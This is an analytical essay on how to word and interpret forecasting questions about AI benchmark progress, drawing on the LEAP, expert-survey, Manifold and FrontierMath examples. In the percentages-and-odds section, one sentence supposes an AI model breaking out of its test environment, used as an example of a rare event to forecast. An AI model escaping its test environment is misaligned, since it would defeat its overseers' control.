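The problem gets worse as the models outgrow the tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In March she reported that Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she called her January forecasts much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval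 was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is about two years of progress at seven months per doubling. If someone had asked when a model would first reach 24 hours, the measurement could not have ruled out that one already had.

### "Never" and open-ended answers

A score question has an answer as long as somebody runs the test, but the record may never reach the score named in a date question. P(M(t) ≥ s) can therefore level off below 100% as t increases, and the remainder is the chance of "never". If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, the forecast still has a median date but no average date, because the average would have to include infinity.

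Most question forms combine "never" with "after the last date on offer". For example, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) asks about ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Its scale runs from 1 October 2024 to 1 January 2030, and forecasters can also put probability before or after those dates. In early 2025 the combined estimate of 12 forecasters had a median of August 2025, with 0.2% after the upper end. That 0.2% covers both a forecaster who expects the score in 2031 and one who thinks it impossible. Another 3.0% was before the lower end, the day the question opened, and could be right only if a system had already reached 85%.

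Typed answers also cause trouble because a few extreme replies can distort the mean. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how many years it would take until various milestones were feasible. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team entered as 100,000,000 years. Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw replies in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that, for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median reply was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred replies would be enough to produce that mean.

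Grace and colleagues avoided this by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's replies and averaging the curves. But a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent any chance that the event never happens. It also has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through the three points that each person gave. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%.

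It is safer to ask first whether the event will happen by a set deadline, and then when it will happen if it does. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) did this in Wave 8 of its survey with a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as affordable AI that outdoes skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the year is 2050.

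Anyone who reports such answers has to combine the two steps. A person who holds both of these median views gives AGI by 2050 only an 80% × 50% = 40% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the second answer reaches 62.5%, which is somewhere around 2057, given that the median expert's 75% year was 2065.

### A panel that answered both forms

LEAP's Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, also allows a comparison of score and date answers from one panel. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. They also forecast when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours.

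The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one about every seven months. The median expert also gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. Growth from 3.4 to 8 hours is 1.23 doublings, and it would take 36 months if "2030" means January and 48 if it means December. That is one doubling every 29 to 39 months. The same sums for all three groups give:

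| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Median year for 8 hours | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

At seven months per doubling, the experts' 3.4 hours would have become eight hours around September 2027. All three groups' answers imply that growth slows after 2026, and the superforecasters' answers imply the mildest slowdown.

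The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. But uncertainty about the pace is not a good reason to expect one, because a consistent forecaster's median date for eight hours is the date on which their median horizon reaches eight hours, however unsure they are.

Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so this finding gives little reason to expect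 the doublings between 1.5 and 8 hours to get harder.

The wording may explain part of the gap. Tasks of "8 hours or more" include some much longer than eight hours, so a strict reader would expect a later date. Some respondents may also have doubted that METR could measure such a horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50% horizon above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

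The comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that the medians of two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

| Expert | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 hours | 2028 |
| B | 3.4 hours | 2035 |
| C | 5.0 hours | 2030 |

The medians are 3.4 hours and 2030, but none of the three gave both answers, and none of them forecast the pace calculated from the medians. An organiser who has the individual replies should calculate the pace each person's answers imply, then take the median of those paces. The published medians are good evidence that the panel as a whole did not extend its short-term forecast in a straight line, but they can't show how many members were inconsistent.

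On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This roughly doubled the record, 18 days after the survey opened. The new record was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'. For the experts' median to be right, the record would have to grow by only another 10% in almost eight months. People who answered in the last three days may have known of the new figure.

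Such jumps also show how much a date can depend on the exact threshold. A question about when the 80% horizon would reach 3 hours would have resolved on 8 May, but one about 3 hours and 12 minutes would have stayed open until METR published a better result. METR does not promise to test every leading model and says a measurement typically takes at least one or two weeks.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

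A date question can take two forms. The fixed-probabilities form gives the forecaster a probability and asks for a year, while the fixed-years form gives a year and asks for a probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, used both. Some respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "achieved and made public". Others gave the chance of this happening within 1, 5 and 10 years.

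Asking for the year when an event reaches a given probability and asking for its probability by a given year both pick out points on the same curve of probability against time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers, calls the two forms logically equivalent apart from sampling different points. Yet the answers depended on the form in every prediction question in the survey. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives an example from image classification. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance said 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%.

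The largest test is the 2023 round of the same series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. A random half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities form, with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half got the fixed-years form, usually with 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person kept the same form throughout, to limit confusion. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the halves' answers is very unlikely to come from a difference in the people. Most questions went to a random 5–50% of the respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

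The survey's main question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For this one, the longest period in the fixed-years form was 40 years instead of 50, because of a mistake in the first survey that the later ones kept for consistency. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities form and after 34 years in the fixed-years form. Adamczewski's figures for the raw replies, before any curve-fitting, have a similar gap:

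| Chance that machines can do every task | Fixed probabilities (median reply) | Fixed years (median reply) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | beyond the 40 years asked about |

The effect is just as clear for a single job. Half of the researchers asked for the chance that AI would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043 answered 50% or less. Among those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

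Alexander's explanation is that most people make up an answer to such questions on the spot, so small changes in wording can change their answers a lot. Many respondents may have picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem. When the 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions six years later, the median milestone had moved three years further into the future.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know which form of question is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight in their combined forecasts. They also take the gap between the two as a sign that even the combined forecasts are not an accurate guide. Fast progress in AI makes the earlier dates look better in hindsight, but any form that produced earlier answers would look better in such a period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still lists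 effects of question form among the main limitations of expert surveys.

Most of this evidence concerns milestones that respondents thought were decades away. The effect may well be smaller for a benchmark with a known current score and a deadline next year. It also can't explain the gap in LEAP's answers, because LEAP's experts gave the year with a 50% chance, the form that produced the earlier dates in Grace and colleagues' survey. If LEAP had asked for probabilities by fixed years, the experts' date for eight hours might have been even later than 2030.

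### Which form to use

A score question is usually the better choice for a forecast one or two years ahead on a benchmark with plenty of room for scores to rise. Every forecaster's answer can be checked on a known day, and the answers can serve readers who care about different thresholds. A score question is useless if the benchmark will be saturated by then, because everyone will forecast a score just below the ceiling.

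A date question suits a decision that depends on a particular threshold. Under the European Commission's code, for example, developers are asked to estimate when a model will pass a risk tier. The threshold should be well below the benchmark's ceiling, where the record is likely to be rising fast. The answer format should separate "later" from "never".

Date questions are also harder to score fairly, because the early results come only from events that have already happened. In the 2022 survey, the earliest median year the experts gave for any milestone was 2024, so the nine milestones that Alexander counts as reached by 2023 were all bound to be earlier than the median. Eight of the nine also fell outside the experts' 90% intervals, which is much better evidence that the forecasts were too slow. An organiser can avoid this bias by scoring every question on a fixed date, including those whose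 event has not happened, using the probability each forecaster gave that the event would happen by then.

Organisers should use the same form in every round. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Answers to the two forms differed by 17 years in 2023, so switching forms between rounds could have hidden that shift or more than doubled it.

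With hundreds of respondents, the organiser can give each form of the question to a random half, as Grace and colleagues did, and report both results. A workshop of eight people is too small to split, so everyone can instead fill in a grid with two or three scores along one side and two or three dates along the other, giving the chance that the record reaches each score by each date. Each cell is a yes/no question, which the organiser can mark with the Brier score. The grid uses the fixed-years form, which may lead people to forecast later dates, so each person should also name the year by which the record has an even chance of reaching one of the scores. If that year doesn't fit their grid, they should decide which answer to change.

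## Wording, answer ranges and reference figures that shift the replies

Two organisers can ask about the same benchmark, for the same date and under the same rules, and still collect different forecasts. The answer ranges offered, the figures shown next to the question and the format in which people must give probabilities can all shift the replies. Some wordings also make the replies impossible to interpret afterwards.

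### Answer ranges

Manifold first ran *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* with five answer ranges. The lowest began at 2%, the record before OpenAI announced o3. By 18 January 2025, when everyone knew of o3's 24%, the market gave these probabilities:

| Record score at the end of 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2–5% | 0.6% |
| 5–10% | 0.5% |
| 10–20% | 0.7% |
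| 20–30% | 9% |
| 30–100% | 89% |

Traders clearly expected a score above 30%, but we can learn almost nothing else from the prices. Spreading the top range's probability evenly gives a median of 61%, but that number comes almost entirely from assuming an even spread, and the true median could have been 35% or 95%. We can also learn little about who forecasts well, because a trader who expected 41% and one who expected 95% would both have bought the top range and been right.

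Manifold opened a replacement market with narrower ranges, and its early prices implied a median of about 56%. One trader had proposed ranges of 5 or 10 points. Manifold said it doesn't start with 20 ranges because each answer needs enough money behind it to give a useful price, and that it would open a new market whenever AI exceeded expectations. A survey doesn't need money behind each answer, but few people will fill in 20 boxes carefully.

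Ranges can also influence the answer. Someone with no idea what will happen might give every range the same probability. With Manifold's original ranges, that would mean an 80% chance of a score below 30%. With the six replacement ranges, it would mean only a 17% chance of a score below 35%. Few people are that uninformed, but anyone who feels obliged to give every range some probability will be pulled in the same direction.

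To set the ranges, the organiser can start with a rough forecast and choose edges that divide it fairly evenly. For FrontierMath after o3, this might have been a 10% chance of a score below 28%, a 25% chance of one below 35%, and a median of 45%, with a 25% chance of 60% or more and a 10% chance of 80% or more. Those figures give six ranges:

| Range | Share of the rough forecast |
|---|---|
| Below 28% | 10% |
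| 28–35% | 15% |
| 35–45% | 25% |
| 45–60% | 25% |
| 60–80% | 15% |
| 80% or more | 10% |

On the same rough forecast, Manifold's 30–100% range would hold about 86% of the probability, a clear sign that it needed splitting. The organiser's guess may be badly wrong, so the replies are worth checking again after any big announcement. If one range now holds more than half of the probability, the organiser can split it and leave the other edges alone. This keeps earlier replies comparable with later ones, which a completely new set of ranges would not do.

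Questions need a rule for scores that fall exactly on the boundary between two answer ranges. Manifold put them in the higher range. Such scores are possible on a test with a fixed number of problems. For example, 87 correct answers out of 290 is exactly 30%. The rule should also cover whether 29.7% counts as 30% if the tester publishes only whole numbers.

Another option is to drop the ranges and ask for scores at fixed probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats with 1,147 people, who forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people gave a probability for each of several ranges. In the other, they typed five values that they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Accuracy in the first survey correlated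 with accuracy in the fifth at 0.58 when people typed values, compared with 0.26 when they used ranges.

Typed values are therefore better for identifying good forecasters, but they don't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. They also confused some people, who entered the five values in reverse order or put the highest in the middle. An online form can catch this by rejecting values that don't rise. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, forecast dates shifted depending on whether the questions fixed the values or the probabilities, as they had in the pilot studies.

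### Reference figures

Most survey respondents take the current record from the question itself, so an outdated figure affects their forecasts. When AI Digest's 2025 survey opened, it gave the record on SWE-bench Verified as 55%, set by Amazon's Q Developer Agent. The o3 model raised the record to 71.7%. Epoch AI noticed that some of the lower forecasts started from 55%, probably because the organisers didn't update their reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened.

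How much the old reference figure of 55% lowers a forecast depends on how people use it. Someone who adds the points they expect AI to gain will forecast 16.7 points lower than if they had started from o3's score. Someone who expects AI to close a certain share of the gap to 100% will be less affected. The survey's median forecast was 88%, which means closing 58% of the gap that remained after o3. Closing the same share from 55% gives 81%, or 7 points less. The actual result was 80.9%, so someone who combined the old figure with the median forecaster's optimism would have been right by luck. An accurate forecast is therefore poor evidence that the reference figure was sound.

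When people forecast by multiplying a starting figure, any percentage error in that figure carries over in full to the forecast. The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year. The question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of that year at $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of the later figure would have been $21.8 billion. The actual result was $30.4 billion, so the old starting figure would explain about 40% of the shortfall. Epoch AI's own estimate of this effect is more cautious, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

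The printed revenue figure may also have prevented a mistake. A reader could easily have thought the question was about total revenue during 2025, which would be much lower than the annualised rate at the end of a year of fast growth. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant the annualised rate and two the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland argued that the confusion would hardly have mattered, because the starting figure was annualised, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have reached the same forecast under either reading.

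Sometimes a question leaves out the maximum score. For RE-Bench, the survey's "more info" section listed an estimated maximum for each of the seven tasks, but not their average, 1.82. Some people forecast a higher score than that. They may have thought the estimates were too low, but after reading their explanations, Epoch AI suspects they never considered the limit.

The fix is to calculate the average and put it directly under the question. An online form could also ask anyone who enters more than 1.82 to confirm the figure. It should still accept the entry, since the maxima are estimates and an AI might find a solution that beats them.

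Choosing a reference figure can take judgment, even when the figure is the current record. On Manifold, a trader asked what o3's FrontierMath score would be under AI Digest's rule that an AI may cost no more to run than people would for the same result. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the company had spent, so the organisers estimated how the costs of o3 and of human mathematicians rose with the score, and found the score at which the two were equal. Their first estimate was 16%. They then decided that they had probably misread a remark about o3's costs, changed some other assumptions and arrived at 24%. A reader who saw only the 24% would not have known how uncertain it was.

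People are anchored when a number pulls their forecast further than its value as evidence justifies. A change in forecasts after a new figure appears isn't enough to show anchoring. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3's announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters gave o3 slightly too much weight. But o3's score was new evidence that should have raised the forecasts a great deal, and the overshoot could equally have come from a reasonable expectation that turned out wrong.

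An organiser with enough respondents can test for anchoring. A question on SWE-bench Verified, for example, could have shown everyone both records, 55% and 71.7%, with their dates, but displayed the older record in large type at the top for a random half and the newer one for the rest. Both groups would have had the same information, so any difference between their forecasts larger than chance would have been due to anchoring.

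Leaving out the figures would be worse, because many people would guess the current record. A good question gives the latest record with its date, tester and test setup, two or three earlier records to show the pace, and the ceiling. The tester should be the one whose measurement will decide the answer. If a new record arrives while the survey is open, the organiser should update the figure the same day, invite earlier respondents to revise, and store each reply with the figure the respondent saw.

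### Questions about what a panel will say

Some questions can't be settled by a score, so the organiser lets a panel decide. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, did this in its first survey, which described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert's forecast was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute reported these forecast shares as chances, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress.

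Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, but not 55%. Another blogger, titotal, wrote a full analysis of the error and, by Bouchard's account, persuaded the institute to correct it.

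The confusion is between three questions. Take a forecaster who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if not:

| Question | This forecaster's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
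| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% or 20%, depending on the scoring |

The first two answers agree only because this forecaster is sure that most of the panel will get it right. The third has two possible values because the forecaster expects one of two very different shares. Their probability-weighted average is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, while the median is 20%, because that share has a 77% chance. The forecaster does best by answering 36% if the organiser penalises the squared error, or 20% if the organiser penalises the absolute error. LEAP used squared errors, so this person should have answered 36% despite believing that rapid progress had only a 23% chance.

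Readers can also work backwards from the published figure. Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b the share that would choose it otherwise. If answers are scored by squared error, the best answer is b + (a − b)p. If a is 90% and b is 20%, an answer of 23% implies that p is only about 4%. If b is 10% instead, p is about 16%. The answer is sure to equal p only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

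These calculations assume that people answered the question as written, and some did not. One of the panel's forecasters admitted on the forum that they had read it as a question about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Anyone who did the same, or who entered their own probability of rapid progress, answered a different question. Nobody can now separate these replies from the rest, so the 23% can't be converted into a belief about AI.

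One of the LEAP report's authors defended the format, saying it gives the question a definite answer and so lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. The panel's votes can be counted in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. One of the institute's researchers also thought the error made little difference to the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. That is reasonable, although the figure appeared prominently in the institute's announcement of the survey. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

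Asking two questions works better. Respondents first give their own probability of rapid progress, which the organiser reports but doesn't score. They then give the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, which the organiser can score in 2030. A large gap between the two answers shows that the respondent doesn't trust the panel's judgment. LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence already takes the second form, with respondents estimating the chance that most of the panel will agree that it exists. Forecasts of benchmark scores rarely need a panel, but one may have to decide whether a revised benchmark is of "comparable difficulty", and the same confusion can arise.

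Bouchard also complained that the scenarios included no option for little or no progress. Even the slow one had AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. This is the reverse of Manifold's mistake, because too much of the bottom of the scale is left undivided. Calling this scenario "slow" may also lead people to treat it as the least that could happen.

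The report's author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them can't have found it very demanding. Bouchard answered that a high figure could equally have been used as evidence that the wording did no harm, because it would suggest that respondents hadn't been misled.

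Bouchard is right that one version of a question can't reveal the effect of its wording. The organiser has to give different versions to random groups, as the institute is doing within LEAP. Adding an option for "less progress than in any of these scenarios" would have been easy. The institute also tried versions that described what AI could already do, but its researchers worried that a longer survey would lower the quality of the answers.

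### Percentages and odds

For very unlikely events, the way people write a probability can affect the answers more than anything else in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes evidence of this from the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Besides the tournament's experts and superforecasters, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

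In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, among them a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn American becoming president (1 in 10 million). The results were:

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
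| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute's second survey changed the format and also added a list of examples, some of them extremely unlikely. The result therefore doesn't prove that odds give lower answers than percentages, though people often cite it as proof. In the forum discussion of the results, one reader expected the examples to matter more and another expected the format to. One of them proposed an experiment in which one group would see examples as percentages, including the very rare ones, and the other would see mostly common events as odds.

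Earlier research suggests that both matter. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) reports three experiments on unlikely hazards. People gave very different estimates depending on whether they answered in the form "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Showing them the likelihoods of other risks did not reduce this difference, but it reduced gross overestimates of rare events. Neither format was a percentage, so the experiments don't show how much of the 750,000-fold drop came from the format.

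The percentages are probably high because people tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. Someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" may write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on another without noticing that the second is 10,000 times smaller. A Forecasting Research Institute employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because the experts had already thought about the topics and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the follow-up covered only the public. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still be large.

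Most benchmark forecasts avoid this problem because a median and an 80% interval depend on probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, where people are much less likely to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The answer format matters when the organiser asks about something very unlikely, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. If a company puts that chance at 2% in one format and 1 in 5,000 in another, the question's value of information is about 100 times lower with the second answer, and the company might drop a question it would otherwise have kept.

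Scoring the forecasts won't quickly show which format is better. The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 1 in 15 million. If the event does not happen, they score 0.0025 and practically zero, and if it does, both score close to 1. The logarithmic score separates them clearly when the event happens, at 3.0 against 16.5, but events this rare almost never happen during a survey.

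The practical fix is to show people both percentages and odds. A respondent types a percentage, with decimals allowed, and the form displays the equivalent odds, so that 0.5% appears as "1 in 200". The respondent can then change the answer. Any examples the organiser adds should run evenly from common events to rare ones, because a list of mostly very rare events may pull the answers down. The organiser should keep the format and the examples the same in every round of a survey.

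### Testing the question on a few people

An organiser can find many of these faults in an afternoon by asking a few people to restate the question in their own words. They should resemble the people who will take the survey, and none of them should have helped to write it. The organiser sees them one at a time:

1. The tester reads the question once, at normal speed and on the real form, and enters an answer.
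2. The organiser hides the question and asks, "What did it ask you, and what does the number you entered mean?"
3. The tester explains how they arrived at the number, including which reference figures they used.
4. The organiser describes two or three invented outcomes, such as a record set by an unreleased model, and asks how the question would resolve in each.
5. The organiser rewrites whatever went wrong and tries the new version on different people, since the first group now knows what the question is supposed to mean.

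The second step is the most useful. A LEAP tester who said "I think there's a 23% chance that progress will be rapid" would have exposed the problem. On AI Digest's revenue question, the same step would have shown whether people meant the annualised rate or the full year, which two-thirds of the written explanations left unclear. The third step would probably have shown that people were ignoring the maximum on RE-Bench.

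People who have misread a question usually think they understood it, so most of them will say yes if asked whether it is clear. Asking whether a question is clear is therefore no substitute for step 2.

Five testers are enough to find a common misreading but not a rare one. If 30% of readers would misunderstand the question, the chance that all five testers understand it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If only 10% would, the chance is 59%. For a large survey, it makes sense to follow the interviews with a trial run of about 30 people, with an extra text box that asks, "In your own words, what does your answer mean?" With 30 people, the chance of missing a misreading that affects 10% of readers falls to 4%.

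## Making a first estimate from past scores

The quickest way to forecast a record score is to draw a line through the earlier records and extend it. An organiser can do this in an hour, and it gives forecasters a starting figure that nobody in the room has to defend. But the organiser has to choose which scores to use and how to scale them, and on FrontierMath two reasonable choices gave forecasts for September 2026 almost 30 points apart.

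### Extending one benchmark's record

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the record scores from one tester, with the release date of each model that set a record.
2. Rescale the scores so that pure guessing counts as 0% and the ceiling as 100%.
3. Put the scores on a scale on which progress looks roughly straight, and fit a line.
4. Extend the line to the forecast date and convert the result back into a score.
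5. Widen the interval to allow for a sudden jump.

The scores should come from one tester because a difference in test setup can look like months of progress. Combining OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for o3 would have had this effect. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore prepared its data in four ways, one of which filled in a value for every day between records. The main conclusions were the same all four ways, so a plain list of records is usually enough.

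The second step matters most on multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing alone earns about 25%, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out. If p is the published score, g the guessing score and c the ceiling, the rescaled score is

x = (p − g) / (c − g)

On a four-option test with a ceiling of 95%, a published score of 60% is therefore only halfway up the usable range.

For the third step there are two common scales. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that the record gains the same number of points every year. If x₀ and x₁ are the scores at times t₀ and t₁, the forecast for time t is

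x(t) = x₁ + b(t − t₁), where b = (x₁ − x₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

The trouble is that this line eventually passes 100%. A log-odds extrapolation avoids this by first converting each score into

L = ln(x / (1 − x))

It then extends a straight line through the converted scores and converts the result back:

L(t) = L₁ + k(t − t₁), where k = (L₁ − L₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

x(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L(t)))

The result is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top. With more than two scores, a spreadsheet can find the slope by least squares.

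The size of a step depends on the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, close to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% is also two percentage points, but it adds only 0.20. A benchmark can therefore have moved substantially even when its score is only 4%. One of two reasons Todd gives for his early forecasts being too slow is that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected for this.

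Very low scores are also noisy. On a test of 300 problems, a score of 2% means six correct answers, and three more or fewer would change the log-odds by about as much as several months of progress. It is better to rely on scores between roughly 10% and 90% where there are enough of them.

### FrontierMath worked through

Suppose an organiser wanted a forecast for Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath in January 2026, when the record was 40.7%. The record a year earlier could be taken as 2%, the figure from before OpenAI announced o3, or 18.7%, Epoch AI's own measurement of o3. Either is a defensible starting point for a trend line covering 2025.

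From 18.7% to 40.7%, the log-odds rose from −1.47 to −0.38, a gain of 1.09. Adding another 1.09 gives 0.72 for the end of 2026, which converts back to 67%. From 2% the gain is 3.52, and the same sum gives 96%. The two starting points and two scales give these forecasts:

| Starting score and scale | 5 March 2026 | End of September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7%, straight line | 45% | 57% | 63% |
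| 18.7%, log-odds | 45% | 61% | 67% |
| 2%, straight line | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| 2%, log-odds | 56% | 90% | 96% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, and it scored 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is about midway between the two log-odds lines. According to Todd, the record was 94% by September. The line from 2% came close, and the line from 18.7% was more than 30 points too low.

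In January nobody knew which starting point would do better, and most people would have had good reason to prefer 18.7%, since o3 already existed and 2% was out of date.

The forecast also depends on the date used for o3. Epoch AI measured the version that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, four months after the announcement. Dating the 18.7% score to April means the same gain took only eight and a half months, which raises the forecast for the end of 2026 from 67% to 76%.

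### The ceiling nobody knew about

The comparison with 94% has a serious flaw, because that score is on the version of FrontierMath that Epoch AI released in June 2026, while the earlier scores are on the old version. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the old version's error rate as 43% in Tiers 1–3. If no system could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was about 57%. All four forecasts for the end of 2026 in the table above would then be too high for the old version, three of them by a wide margin.

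We can redo the sum with a ceiling of 57%. The 18.7% becomes 33% of the sound problems, and the 40.7% becomes 71%. Extending the log-odds from there gives forecasts that can be compared with scores on the new version, as long as the corrected problems are about as hard as the ones that were sound all along:

| Share of sound problems solved | 5 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
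| Line from 18.7% | 77% | 84% | 89% |
| Line from 2% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Actual record | 88% (converted from 50%) | 87% | 94% |

The June figure is Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 on the new version. It is slightly below the converted score for March, so the conversion is rough. Even so, changing the starting point now moves the September forecast by 9 points instead of 29. Much of the surprising rise from 40.7% to 94% in 2026 came from repairing the test.

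A forecaster probably could not have found the right ceiling in January from public information. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and took 10% as a cautious figure. Using a ceiling of 90% lowers the forecast only from 67% to 65%.

In the first of that October study's 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems. A second run raised the share solved at least once by 5.4 points, but going from 16 runs to 32 raised it by only 1.5. GPT-5 then had another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had ever solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI guessed that even if all the models were run endlessly, the share solved at least once would rise from 57% to less than 70%. After allowing for 10% faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% of the test was sound but beyond the models'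 ability.

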